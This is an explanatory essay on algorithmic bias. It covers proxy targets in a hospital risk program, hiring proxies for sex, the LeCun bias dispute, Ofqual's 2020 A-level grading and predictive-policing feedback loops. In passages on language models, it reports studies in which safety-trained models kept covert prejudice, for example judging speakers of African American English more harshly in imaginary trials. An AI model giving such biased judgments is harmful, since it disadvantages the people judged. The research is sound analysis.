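The model gives group A twice the risk of group B, although the groups are identical.

Testing the model in the usual way won't reveal this. Suppose the developers set aside half of each group before training. The model predicts 30 cases among the 500 people from group A and 15 among the 500 from group B. The records contain about the same numbers, so the model passes for both groups. A model that gave everybody the true risk of 10% would predict 50 cases in each half-group, and the developers would reject it as badly wrong. With 100,000 people in each group, they would only become more confident in the 6% and 3% rates.

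The developers can't tell from the records whether there is a problem. Group B's 3% could come from a true rate of 10% and a 30% chance of being recorded, or from a true rate of 5% and a 60% chance. In the second case, group B does have half the risk, and the model gets the comparison right. *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that, in general, nobody can tell biased measurement from a real difference using the data alone. The developers would need outside evidence, such as a survey of crime victims or an audit of randomly chosen claims.

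*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies this reasoning to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, so information about neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. If the police also patrol where the records show the most crime, the records can become even more skewed. The distortion presumably varies by offence, since the police learn of most murders but very little drug use.

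### Medical costs as a proxy for illness

American hospitals and insurers use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs cover about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of them. The researchers had unusually good access to its inputs, predictions and target variable, together with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

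The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At equal scores, they also had worse blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and diabetes. The diabetes test may relate to blood sugar differently across ethnic groups, which could explain part of the diabetes gap, but Black patients were also sicker on the other measures.

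The program did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and by that standard it treated Black and white patients almost equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same costs.

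Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in costs. All these patients had insurance, but poorer people can find it harder to travel to a doctor or take time off work. Many Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

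The researchers then trained three new programs on the same patients, changing only the target variable. Here are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target variable | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
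| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the total illness but less of the total spending.

The study's larger headline estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the qualifying line with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the line were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no one could know in advance, so the retrained programs are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

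Doctors barely corrected the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost, without adding patients or using a new statistical technique. The number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

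Choosing cost was understandable because the extra help was partly meant to save money, insurers already had the figures, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used programs. The bias could arise without anyone being prejudiced against Black patients. Illness is harder to measure, and even a count of chronic conditions is a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the true gap in health may have been even larger than the one the study found.

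The case changed how researchers check health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks people who publish datasets to flag labels that depend on proxies, and gives cost as an example. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a statistic that can help developers choose a target in advance. Among high-risk patients, the statistic showed a large racial difference when the target was total cost and no significant difference when it was chronic conditions.

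The danger now extends to health insurers' coverage decisions. Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a study of AI in these decisions, warned in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (2026) that AI could "replicate a bad human system" because it would be training on that system's data. The study also found benefits.

### Why deleting sex or race is not enough

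The health program was biased even though it never used race. The usual example of the same failure is a hiring tool that Amazon tried to build in 2015 and later abandoned. According to Parametric Press, the company trained it on résumés from a ten-year period, mostly from men. *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that the model didn't use applicants' sex but penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

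The hiring model from the beginning shows how this can happen. The company's files covered 900 men, 60% of whom got high ratings, and 100 women, 45% of whom did, because managers underrated women. Suppose the developers delete sex, but 40 of the women mention a women's club and no man does. (Assume that women who mention a club get the same ratings as women who don't.)

- For people who mention a women's club, the model learns a rate of 45%.
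- For everyone else, it learns (540 + 27) / 960, or about 59%.

Deleting sex from the data therefore helps the 60 women whom the model can't distinguish from men, but not the other 40. With enough clues, such as sports, colleges and turns of phrase, the model could identify nearly all 100 women.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then skewed them by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b points from women's. A language model turned each application into about 1,000 numbers, and a second model used these to predict the skewed scores. The researchers left out applicants' recorded sex.

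They measured bias by changing the names, pronouns and other signs of sex in an application and seeing how much the predicted score moved. For these applications, their formula gives

male version's score − female version's score = 2b × 0.91 − 0.64.

The 0.91 measures how much the change affected the model's estimate of whether the applicant was a man. A value of 1 would pass on all of the skew, and 0 would pass on none. With b = 2.5, the same application scores about 3.9 points higher with a man's name and pronouns, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. Almost no women remained in the top 20%.

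Removing names, pronouns and similar clues from the text only partly hid people's gender. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could still tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% with the original text and 50% by guessing.

The formula's other number, −0.64, means that with no skew in the scores, the model slightly favoured women. Isley and colleagues think the data failed to capture some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used signs of sex as a substitute. Another possible explanation of the Amazon case, then, is that the model penalised "women's" because its data left out something relevant to the job that was correlated with sex. If so, the model could have been biased even if the company's hiring records were fair.

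Their remedy is to choose what the model sees instead of trying to remove information about sex. With the admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures of things such as coursework, grades and work experience, and had a language model score every application on them. Models that used only these measures showed almost no bias and selected better applicants, judged by the original scores. When the researchers added the full text back in, the models predicted the skewed scores better but the original scores worse, although developers usually expect extra information to improve predictions.

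Isley and colleagues show that the remedy has a limit, because a model can also pass on a prejudice through a legitimate qualification. They skewed the scores in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. The quality of the selected class fell because an applicant's subject was one of the 396 measures.

Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their datasets, with skewed labels doing the most damage where a model could work out people's group almost perfectly from the remaining information. But removing everything connected with the group may leave very little to predict with. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data. A parole program could ignore ethnic origin, for example, but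 a person's number of earlier offences may also reflect racial bias in policing.

### What language models learn from text

A model can learn social patterns from unlabeled text. Word2Vec, an older program, represents words as lists of numbers and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Buolamwini and Gebru cite research in which Word2Vec completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

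Chatbots are first trained in a similar way, on a far larger scale. If "she" is the pronoun in 90% of the passages about nurses, a model that minimises its prediction error will learn to give "she" a probability of about 90%, whatever proportion of real nurses are women. The two proportions can differ because people don't write about everyone equally or in the same way.

Developers later train out the crudest associations, but subtler ones can survive. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* tested clinical decisions by models that developers had trained to avoid harmful answers. The models didn't use slurs, but when they had to compare patients, they gave slightly lower priority to poorer ones. The study likens this to the known error of doctors who mistake the obstacles poor patients face for irresponsibility.

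Outputs like these can't show which stage of training produced the pattern. Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama is more informative, because the two models already favoured different values when developers had trained them only to predict text. This suggests that the difference came from the text, although the models' designs differ too. In Isley and colleagues' study, a recent general-purpose program from OpenAI turned applications into numbers and preserved signs of the applicants' sex that a careful editor had missed.

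### Is a model that mirrors the world neutral?

A defender of neutrality can reply that a model which accurately reflects the world adds nothing of its own. If the world is unfair, an accurate model will show that, and adjusting its answers would mean replacing evidence with somebody's wishes. Douglas's rule that values must not take the place of evidence seems to support this argument.

Saying that a model only mirrors the world is no defence when people are missing from the sample, because the model is wrong about them. Anyone who wants a model to mirror the world should want the missing people added, even if the model's form could still favour one group afterwards. It is no defence of the oximeter program either, because the program mirrors readings that misstate the oxygen in some patients' blood.

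The health program is a little harder to judge, because it did predict costs accurately, and its makers could say that was its only purpose. But then a hospital looking for its sickest patients was using the wrong program. Whether the program was neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense also depends on its purpose. The wish to save money was an external value if the aim was to find the patients with the greatest needs, but not if saving money was part of the aim.

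The reply is strongest when the records accurately describe an unjust past. If the women in the hiring example performed worse because only men got training, a model that predicts this is accurate, and changing its prediction would make it false. If the model's only aim is to predict performance, it may also be neutral.

But an accurate record of injustice can help people as well as hurt them. Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study were sicker than white patients, probably in part because they had received less care, and they would have benefited from a program that predicted this correctly. A developer who adjusted accurate predictions to make both races look equally healthy would have taken help away from them. So the objection to the hiring model has to be about how the company uses its predictions, not that they reflect an unjust world. The company could use the same scores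 to decide whom to send on a training course.

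## Can a model be biased when its data are sound?

A developer whose dataset has the right people, accurate measurements and a good target variable might expect the model to be unbiased. Many AI researchers seem to expect this too, and they argued bitterly about it in public in June 2020.

### The LeCun dispute

PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns blurred photos of faces into sharp ones. Someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". As Synced (2020) reported, LeCun explained that the system had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and was then co-leading Google's ethical AI team, replied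 that she was sick of this framing.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the rest of the exchange. LeCun pointed out he had never said systems were biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function (the quantity that training is designed to maximize or minimize) and how people deploy the system. But he thought data was now the main one. Older programs relied on features that engineers designed by hand, which introduced the engineers' biases, whereas modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs such as pixels. He said that choosing one standard kind of network over another would not bias a system towards certain types of people, and that the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category.

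This is a serious argument, and better data did seem to matter for PULSE. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that after PULSE was trained on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. A range of 11 points remained, though the figures don't show what caused it.

One of LeCun's critics replied that systems can amplify a small bias in their data. Suppose that 60% of the sharp faces that could have produced a certain blur belong to white people and 40% to Black people, and that the training data have exactly these proportions. A program that always returns the more likely kind of face will return a white face every time. If it instead drew at random from the possible faces, it would return a white face 60% of the time. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rule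 for choosing an answer.

### What "the algorithm itself" could mean

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that people talk past each other in this dispute because they mean different things by "algorithm". Some mean a bit of mathematics or logic, such as Domingos's y = ax + b, which makes the idea that algorithms are biased easy to ridicule. Others mean a whole system in its social setting, such as a police force's use of face recognition, which can obviously be biased. Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, a meaning that falls between these two and is also common in computer science.

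Alphabetical order, for example, favours nobody as an abstract rule, and it does no harm at a conference registration desk. But in 2020 some Toronto school boards used it to assign children to online classes before they had hired enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait an extra two weeks, and most of the children whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson found in American census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

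The Toronto school boards had the children's correct names, so their data contained no errors to correct. The same alphabetical sorting would have been harmless in a different task. Stinson once supervised a university maths exam in a hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The sorting disadvantaged nobody, because these students had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

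Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. In Toronto, the bias was in the rule, but it is hard to say whether the officials should have foreseen the problem.

### Why every learning method needs assumptions

In one sense of the word, all machine learning is biased. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" for whatever leads a program to choose one generalisation over another when both fit the examples equally well. Without such a bias, a program could only repeat the examples it had seen.

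Suppose an input of 1 gave an outcome of 1, and an input of 2 gave an outcome of 2. For an input of 3, a program that assumes a straight line will predict 3, while one that assumes doubling will predict 4. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so we can't use the data to choose between them. More generally, according to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Dotan relied on, a method that does well on some patterns has to do badly on others.

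A model's assumptions can also prevent it from learning a pattern. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, noted that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. For the same reason, a model that can only fit straight lines cannot learn y = x².

This is usually called inductive bias, and LeCun said he hadn't been talking about it. He was right that it differs from what people complain about. The assumption about shapes in LeCun's digit-reading network, for example, favours some patterns over others but doesn't favour any people. An inductive bias becomes a moral problem only if the assumption fits some people better than others, and the resulting errors deprive the people it fits worse of something they have a claim to.

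### One line for two groups

Suppose a clinic wants to predict patients' energy from how much they exercise. For 90% of patients, each extra hour of exercise a week raises energy by one point. For the other 10%, who have an illness that makes exercise exhausting, each extra hour lowers it by one point. Every measurement is exact, and the sample matches the population.

Let x be a patient's hours above or below the average and y the patient's energy above or below the average. Then y = x for the majority and y = −x for the minority. Assume that hours average zero on this scale and vary equally in both groups, with variance V. The developers fit one line for everybody, with slope s, by minimising average squared error:

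0.9 × (1 − s)² × V + 0.1 × (−1 − s)² × V.

The minimum is where the derivative is zero, so −1.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × (1 + s) = 0, which gives s = 0.8.

| | Slope | Squared error for the majority | Squared error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 0.2² × V = 0.04V | 1.8² × V = 3.24V |
| One line, equal numbers | 0 | V | V |
| Separate lines | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

The error for the ill minority is 81 times the majority's. If the clinic had ignored exercise and predicted average energy for everyone, the error would be V for both groups, so the ill patients are worse off with this model than with none. A doctor who relied on it would tell them to exercise more.

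LeCun's remedy of equal numbers doesn't help much here. It reduces the minority's error from 3.24V to V, but only by making the slope zero, so the model predicts the same energy for everybody. The hiring model's single weight for employment gaps had a milder form of the same problem. Both models need a separate slope for each group.

Changing the measure of error can make a model worse for minorities. During the Twitter argument, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested that a face program that minimised absolute error instead of squared error might make more people look Black. In the clinic example, minimising absolute error would give a slope of 1, which is exactly right for the majority but increases the minority's squared error to 4V. El Mhamdi was right that the choice of measure matters, but no single measure is always better for minorities.

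LeCun could reply that modern systems aren't single straight lines. If the clinic's records showed who had the illness, or listed enough symptoms to work it out, a flexible network could learn both slopes on its own. This is a good reply, and it probably explains why leaving a group out of the training data often does little harm. But if hours of exercise are the only input, the average outcome at each x is 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x, and even the most flexible network that minimises squared error will end up with the same line. One could call the missing diagnosis a fault in the data, but sometimes the data include the relevant fact and the law forbids the model to use it, as it may with sex in hiring.

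### When one group's gain is another's loss

In the clinic, separate lines help the minority without hurting the majority, but that isn't always possible. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a standard method that groups data points around a chosen number of centres so that the total squared distance to the centres is as small as possible. If the data contain one large, spread-out group and one small group far away, k-means with two centres can put both centres inside the large group.

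Suppose a county uses k-means to place two health centres along a road. Forty-eight families live at the start of the road, 48 at kilometre 10 and four at kilometre 20. The method puts one centre at the start and the other at kilometre 10.8, so the last four families travel 9.2 km. The county could instead count those four families as one group and the other 96 as another, and minimise the average squared distance for whichever group was worse off. The second centre would then go at about kilometre 15.9. The four families would travel 4.1 km, but the 48 families at kilometre 10 would travel 5.9 km, and total travel would rise from about 74 km to about 298 km.

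I doubt most people would call the first plan unjust just because it favours the majority, though they might if the four families were the only ones without cars. Stinson is right that maximising average accuracy is a choice, and that it suits data clustered around a single central value better than data with several clusters or long tails. But a disparity that results from this choice is not necessarily wrong.

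### The A-level grades of 2020

English pupils take A-level exams at about 18, and university places depend on the results. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, explains in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) why it didn't simply use teachers' estimates. These would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so pupils at cautious schools would have lost out.

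Ofqual illustrates its method with a class of 35:

1. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject.
2. Ofqual looked up the school's past results in the subject. In the example, 6.7% of earlier pupils had got an A*.
3. It compared the classes' results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. On national patterns, this year's class should get 6.5% A*s and the earlier classes should have got 5.2%.
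4. It added the difference to the school's record, scaled down because some pupils had no GCSE data: 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%.
5. In a class of 35, 7.9% is 2.8 pupils, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*. The next five got an A, and so on down to the last pupil, who got a U, which is a fail.
6. The exam boards could then move pupils near a boundary up or down to bring national results into line.

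In a class of this size, the teachers' estimated grades had no effect on the result. Only their ranking did.

Ofqual treated small classes differently, because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It averaged the size of the current and past entries, using a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the rule combined those grades with the statistical prediction, weighting them equally at 10. Above 15, only the prediction counted. Ofqual expected this to favour small classes, since teachers were optimistic, but decided not to mark down larger classes to compensate.

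The exemption had large effects. Only 3.2% of schools and colleges offering music had enough entries for the full statistical treatment, compared with 71.2% of those offering psychology. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and by 0.5 in psychology. At independent (private) schools the share rose from 43.9% to 48.6%, while at sixth-form and further education colleges, which are often large, it rose from 20.5% to 20.8%. Small classes probably explain much of this difference.

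Stinson writes that private-school pupils were more likely to see their grades increase, which is true compared with the previous year. But hardly any pupils received higher grades than their teachers had estimated. Across all schools, the process lowered 39.1% of estimated grades and raised only 2.2%.

### Was the grading model biased?

Stinson thinks the A-level data were reasonably sound. They included every school's record, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. On this view, the fault was in how the model used a school's past results to limit the grades an individual pupil could get.

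Stinson says that if a school had never had an A*, the model could not predict one. This is slightly too strong, because a class with better GCSEs than its predecessors could earn some, but one brilliant pupil would rarely be enough. Suppose a class of 30 at a school with no past A*s matches earlier classes, except that a pupil from the top tenth nationally has replaced a middling one. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. The class's predicted share of A*s therefore rises by (36.1 − 0.5)/30, or about 1.2 percentage points, which is 0.36 of a pupil and rounds to none. Even if her teachers had excellent evidence that she would get an A*, the model could not use it.

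Ofqual compared the results of different groups with those of previous years and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Among pupils from the poorest third of areas, 21.0% of grades were A or above, up from 20.0% in 2019. For the richest third, the figure was 28.3%, up from 27.6%. By this standard the model was unbiased, since it left the gap between rich and poor about where it had been. But averages for large groups can't show whether a pupil who had outperformed her school was right to complain that her grade, which was supposed to describe her own achievement, partly described that of earlier pupils.

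After a consultation, Ofqual decided to put more weight on a school's past results than on teachers' grades. It also decided not to reflect trends of improvement, because it thought that doing so risked unfairness, so a school that had been getting better every year got no credit for the trend.

Pupils protested in the streets, and Ofqual abandoned the model the week after the results came out. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE, AS, A level, EPQ, AEA summer 2020* (2020) confirms that pupils got the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. This removed the unfairness to outstanding pupils at weak schools, but it brought back the unfairness the model was meant to prevent, between pupils whose teachers graded generously and those whose teachers graded strictly.

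### Recommendations that favour the popular

A recommender system's model helps create its own data. Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends things that similar users liked. Stinson discussed its biases in an earlier paper, *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021). A new film has no ratings, so the system can't recommend it. A popular film collects more ratings, and the system recommends it more often than users' tastes justify.

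Suppose 80% of viewers would enjoy each of two films, and all viewers rate honestly. One film has had 1,000 viewers and the other 10, so they have about 800 likes and 8. A system that ranks films by likes among similar users will show the first to the next 1,000 people, bringing the totals to about 1,600 and 8 even though the films are equally good.

The second film has too few ratings, and the system's own rule keeps the number low. A defender of LeCun's view could call this a data problem, and in a sense it is, but if someone added 792 likes for the second film, the same thing would happen to the next new film. A better fix would be to change the rule, for instance by sometimes showing people films with few ratings.

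Stinson argues that this can harm minorities. If works by and for a minority get fewer recommendations than their ratings deserve, even people who would enjoy them won't find them, and poor sales will make the next work harder to fund. How often this happens is an empirical question, but the tendency of collaborative filtering to favour popular items is well documented. *EquiRate*, a paper on reducing this tendency, cites research in which a tiny fraction of the available items, all popular, was heavily favoured.

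### Prejudice that training leaves behind

Language models are a less clear example, because the text they learn from contains plenty of prejudice. But the training method affects which of those prejudices remain in the model. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in imaginary trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

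When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable answers. Training on human feedback had reduced openly stated prejudice but not the prejudice about dialect.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They adapted psychologists' tests of implicit bias for eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice. The models still showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, for instance when assigning roles to two people. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures don't describe today's chatbots.

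One possible explanation is that raters compare answers to only one prompt at a time. If the model suggests that a speaker of African American English might be a cook, nothing is wrong with that answer by itself. Raters could detect the prejudice only by comparing it with the answers for other speakers, which they never see. More ratings of the same kind would not correct this, however fair-minded the raters were. Developers would have to compare answers across speakers and penalise the differences.

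### Does it matter that somebody chose the model?

A defender of algorithms can accept every one of these cases and still say that the mathematics is not to blame, because somebody chose to fit one line, to rank films by likes and to rely on schools' past results. This defence resembles Pitt's argument that a racist bridge would be evidence only of its planner's values, and it is correct, though limited. Squared error contains no judgment about ill patients. Stinson could agree, because locating a bias in the model doesn't imply that the model is to blame for it. LeCun's own list of causes included the architecture and the objective, so by the end of the argument he and his critics disagreed mainly about how much these matter.

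But the difference matters in practice. Engineers who believe that bias comes from data will respond to the clinic's errors by collecting data from more patients, which won't fix the slope however long they continue. The computer scientist Charles Isbell made a related objection to LeCun, that treating bias as a data problem relieves designers of the responsibility to think about hidden assumptions in their designs.

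The source of a bias also affects who has to answer for the results. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital left junior doctors who worked directly with COVID-19 patients out of its first round of vaccinations, while including senior staff who had no contact with patients. Its trustees blamed "the algorithm", as Stinson recounts. If the bias comes from a rule somebody chose, blaming the algorithm is no excuse, because the people who chose or approved the rule can be asked why.

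Showing that the system served only its aim would not be enough either. Ofqual says that it chose the model that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting protected groups. If accuracy had been its only aim, the model could have been neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense and still have denied a brilliant pupil her A*, because the most accurate rule available for a whole country can be badly wrong about her. In fact, ministers had also told Ofqual to keep national results close to those of earlier years. In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021), Ofqual admits that the approach "did not command public confidence" and records that its chair apologised.

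## How do institutions produce bias that nobody intends?

The hiring company's evening training courses are an example of institutional bias, since they held women back without anybody intending it. The company may have chosen evenings only because the instructor had a day job, and a manager could truthfully say the courses were open to everybody.

The company could fix the problem by moving the courses to lunchtime. But some disadvantages come from the combined rules of many organisations, and no single organisation can remove them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of such cases, which she called structural injustice.

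### Young's account of structural injustice

Young imagines a single mother called Sandy, who has to leave her home when a developer buys the building. She can't afford most of the flats near her work, so she picks one 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children may end up homeless. Himmelreich and Lim point out in *AI and Structural Injustice* that everyone Sandy dealt with may have been decent and obeyed the law. Her old landlord, for example, may have sold the building because he couldn't afford to maintain it.

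*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) adopts Young's definition of structural injustice. Under this definition, injustice is structural when social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people wide opportunities. These processes include laws and customs, but also stereotypes, the distribution of money and even the location of roads. Bad luck alone doesn't meet the definition, so it matters that anyone with low pay, children and few savings could end up where Sandy did.

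### What the account adds to the study of AI

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the American health program underestimated Black patients' needs because less money was spent on their care. Himmelreich and Lim use Young's account to explain this difference in spending. The causes of the difference, such as doctors' stereotypes, distance from clinics and distrust of the medical system, can't be traced to any single decision. A developer who checked only whether the hospital's doctors were racist might have found nothing wrong with the cost data. Asking how patients come to have medical costs would have given the developer several reasons to doubt the data.

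Lin and Chen go further and define AI bias itself as a form of structural injustice. On their definition, an AI system is biased when it interacts with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse, giving some groups undeserved burdens and others unearned benefits. This implies that the same program could be biased in one country and unbiased in another, which is plausible, since alphabetical order did harm in Toronto's online classes but none in Stinson's exam hall. It also implies that engineers can't establish whether a program is biased by testing the program alone.

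*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) uses a story like Sandy's to criticise fairness measures, the statistics that compare a system's results across groups. Mandy is a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up rents. After her landlord evicts her, she applies for a loan from a program the company designed to satisfy a measure of equal opportunity. She gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But rents are as high as before, and Mandy will probably fall into debt.

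The loan program isn't biased against Mandy, and a less fair one would not have lowered her rent. Kasirzadeh argues that a statistic about who gets loans can't detect an injustice that would remain however the company distributed the loans. This is a good reason to distrust the company's announcement but a weaker reason to stop measuring who gets loans, and Kasirzadeh agrees that distribution matters.

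### Four decisions outside the model

An organisation can disadvantage people through what it chooses to predict, who it uses the system on, what it does with the scores and what it records afterwards.

The choice of what to predict often depends on where there is money and data. Lin and Chen report that American research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is similarly severe. If developers build a program for cystic fibrosis because there is better data on it, the program could work equally well for every patient with the disease and still widen the health gap between Black and white people.

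Suppose a city has 1,000 benefit claimants and 1,000 business owners, and 50 people in each group are cheating. The city runs a fraud model on the claimants and catches 40 of the cheats. It audits only a few businesses and catches two. Even if the model never flags an innocent person, a dishonest claimant is 20 times as likely to be caught as a dishonest business owner.

Institutions also choose what happens to people with high scores. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how a Chicago police commander went to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and had not committed a crime. He was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", a forecast of who might be involved in violence. The city could have used the same forecast to offer people help.

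The last decision, what to record, can be the most damaging because it affects later predictions.

### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose ten crimes happen every week in each of two districts, A and B. The police have recorded 11 past incidents in A and 10 in B, perhaps because an officer happened to walk past a fight in A. Each week they send all their patrols to the district with more recorded incidents. The patrols record every crime there, and nobody records crime in the other district.

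| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After week 1 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| After week 2 | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| After week 3 | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| After week 10 | 111 | 10 | 92% |

After ten weeks, A appears to have 11 times as much crime as B. Every entry in the records is true, and no officer has treated anyone in A unfairly. But the rule for sending out patrols has made the data a biased measure of crime.

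A less extreme rule would split the patrols in proportion to the records. A would then get 52.4% of the patrols and, on average, 52.4% of the newly recorded crimes. The original error wouldn't grow on average, but the new data wouldn't correct it either.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse the proportional rule using an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded incidents in A and black balls those in B. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and the only officer goes to the area it represents. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

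When the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle almost anywhere. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 11 red balls and 10 black ones, A's final share will usually be between 32% and 73%. The police could therefore collect data for a century without learning that the districts have equal crime.

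If crime differs even slightly, the result is worse. Say that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%, if patrols are to match crime. But suppose B is already getting 60%. Its share of new records will be

(0.6 × 11) / (0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10) = 62%.

That raises B's share of the patrols, which raises its share of the records again. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

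### Drug arrests in Oakland

Real police departments have more than one officer and get many of their reports from residents. Lum and Isaac examined what might happen with real records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's, then compared the estimates with drug arrests in 2010. A few mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

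They then gave the arrest records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. For each day of 2011, the algorithm picked places for extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime, and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

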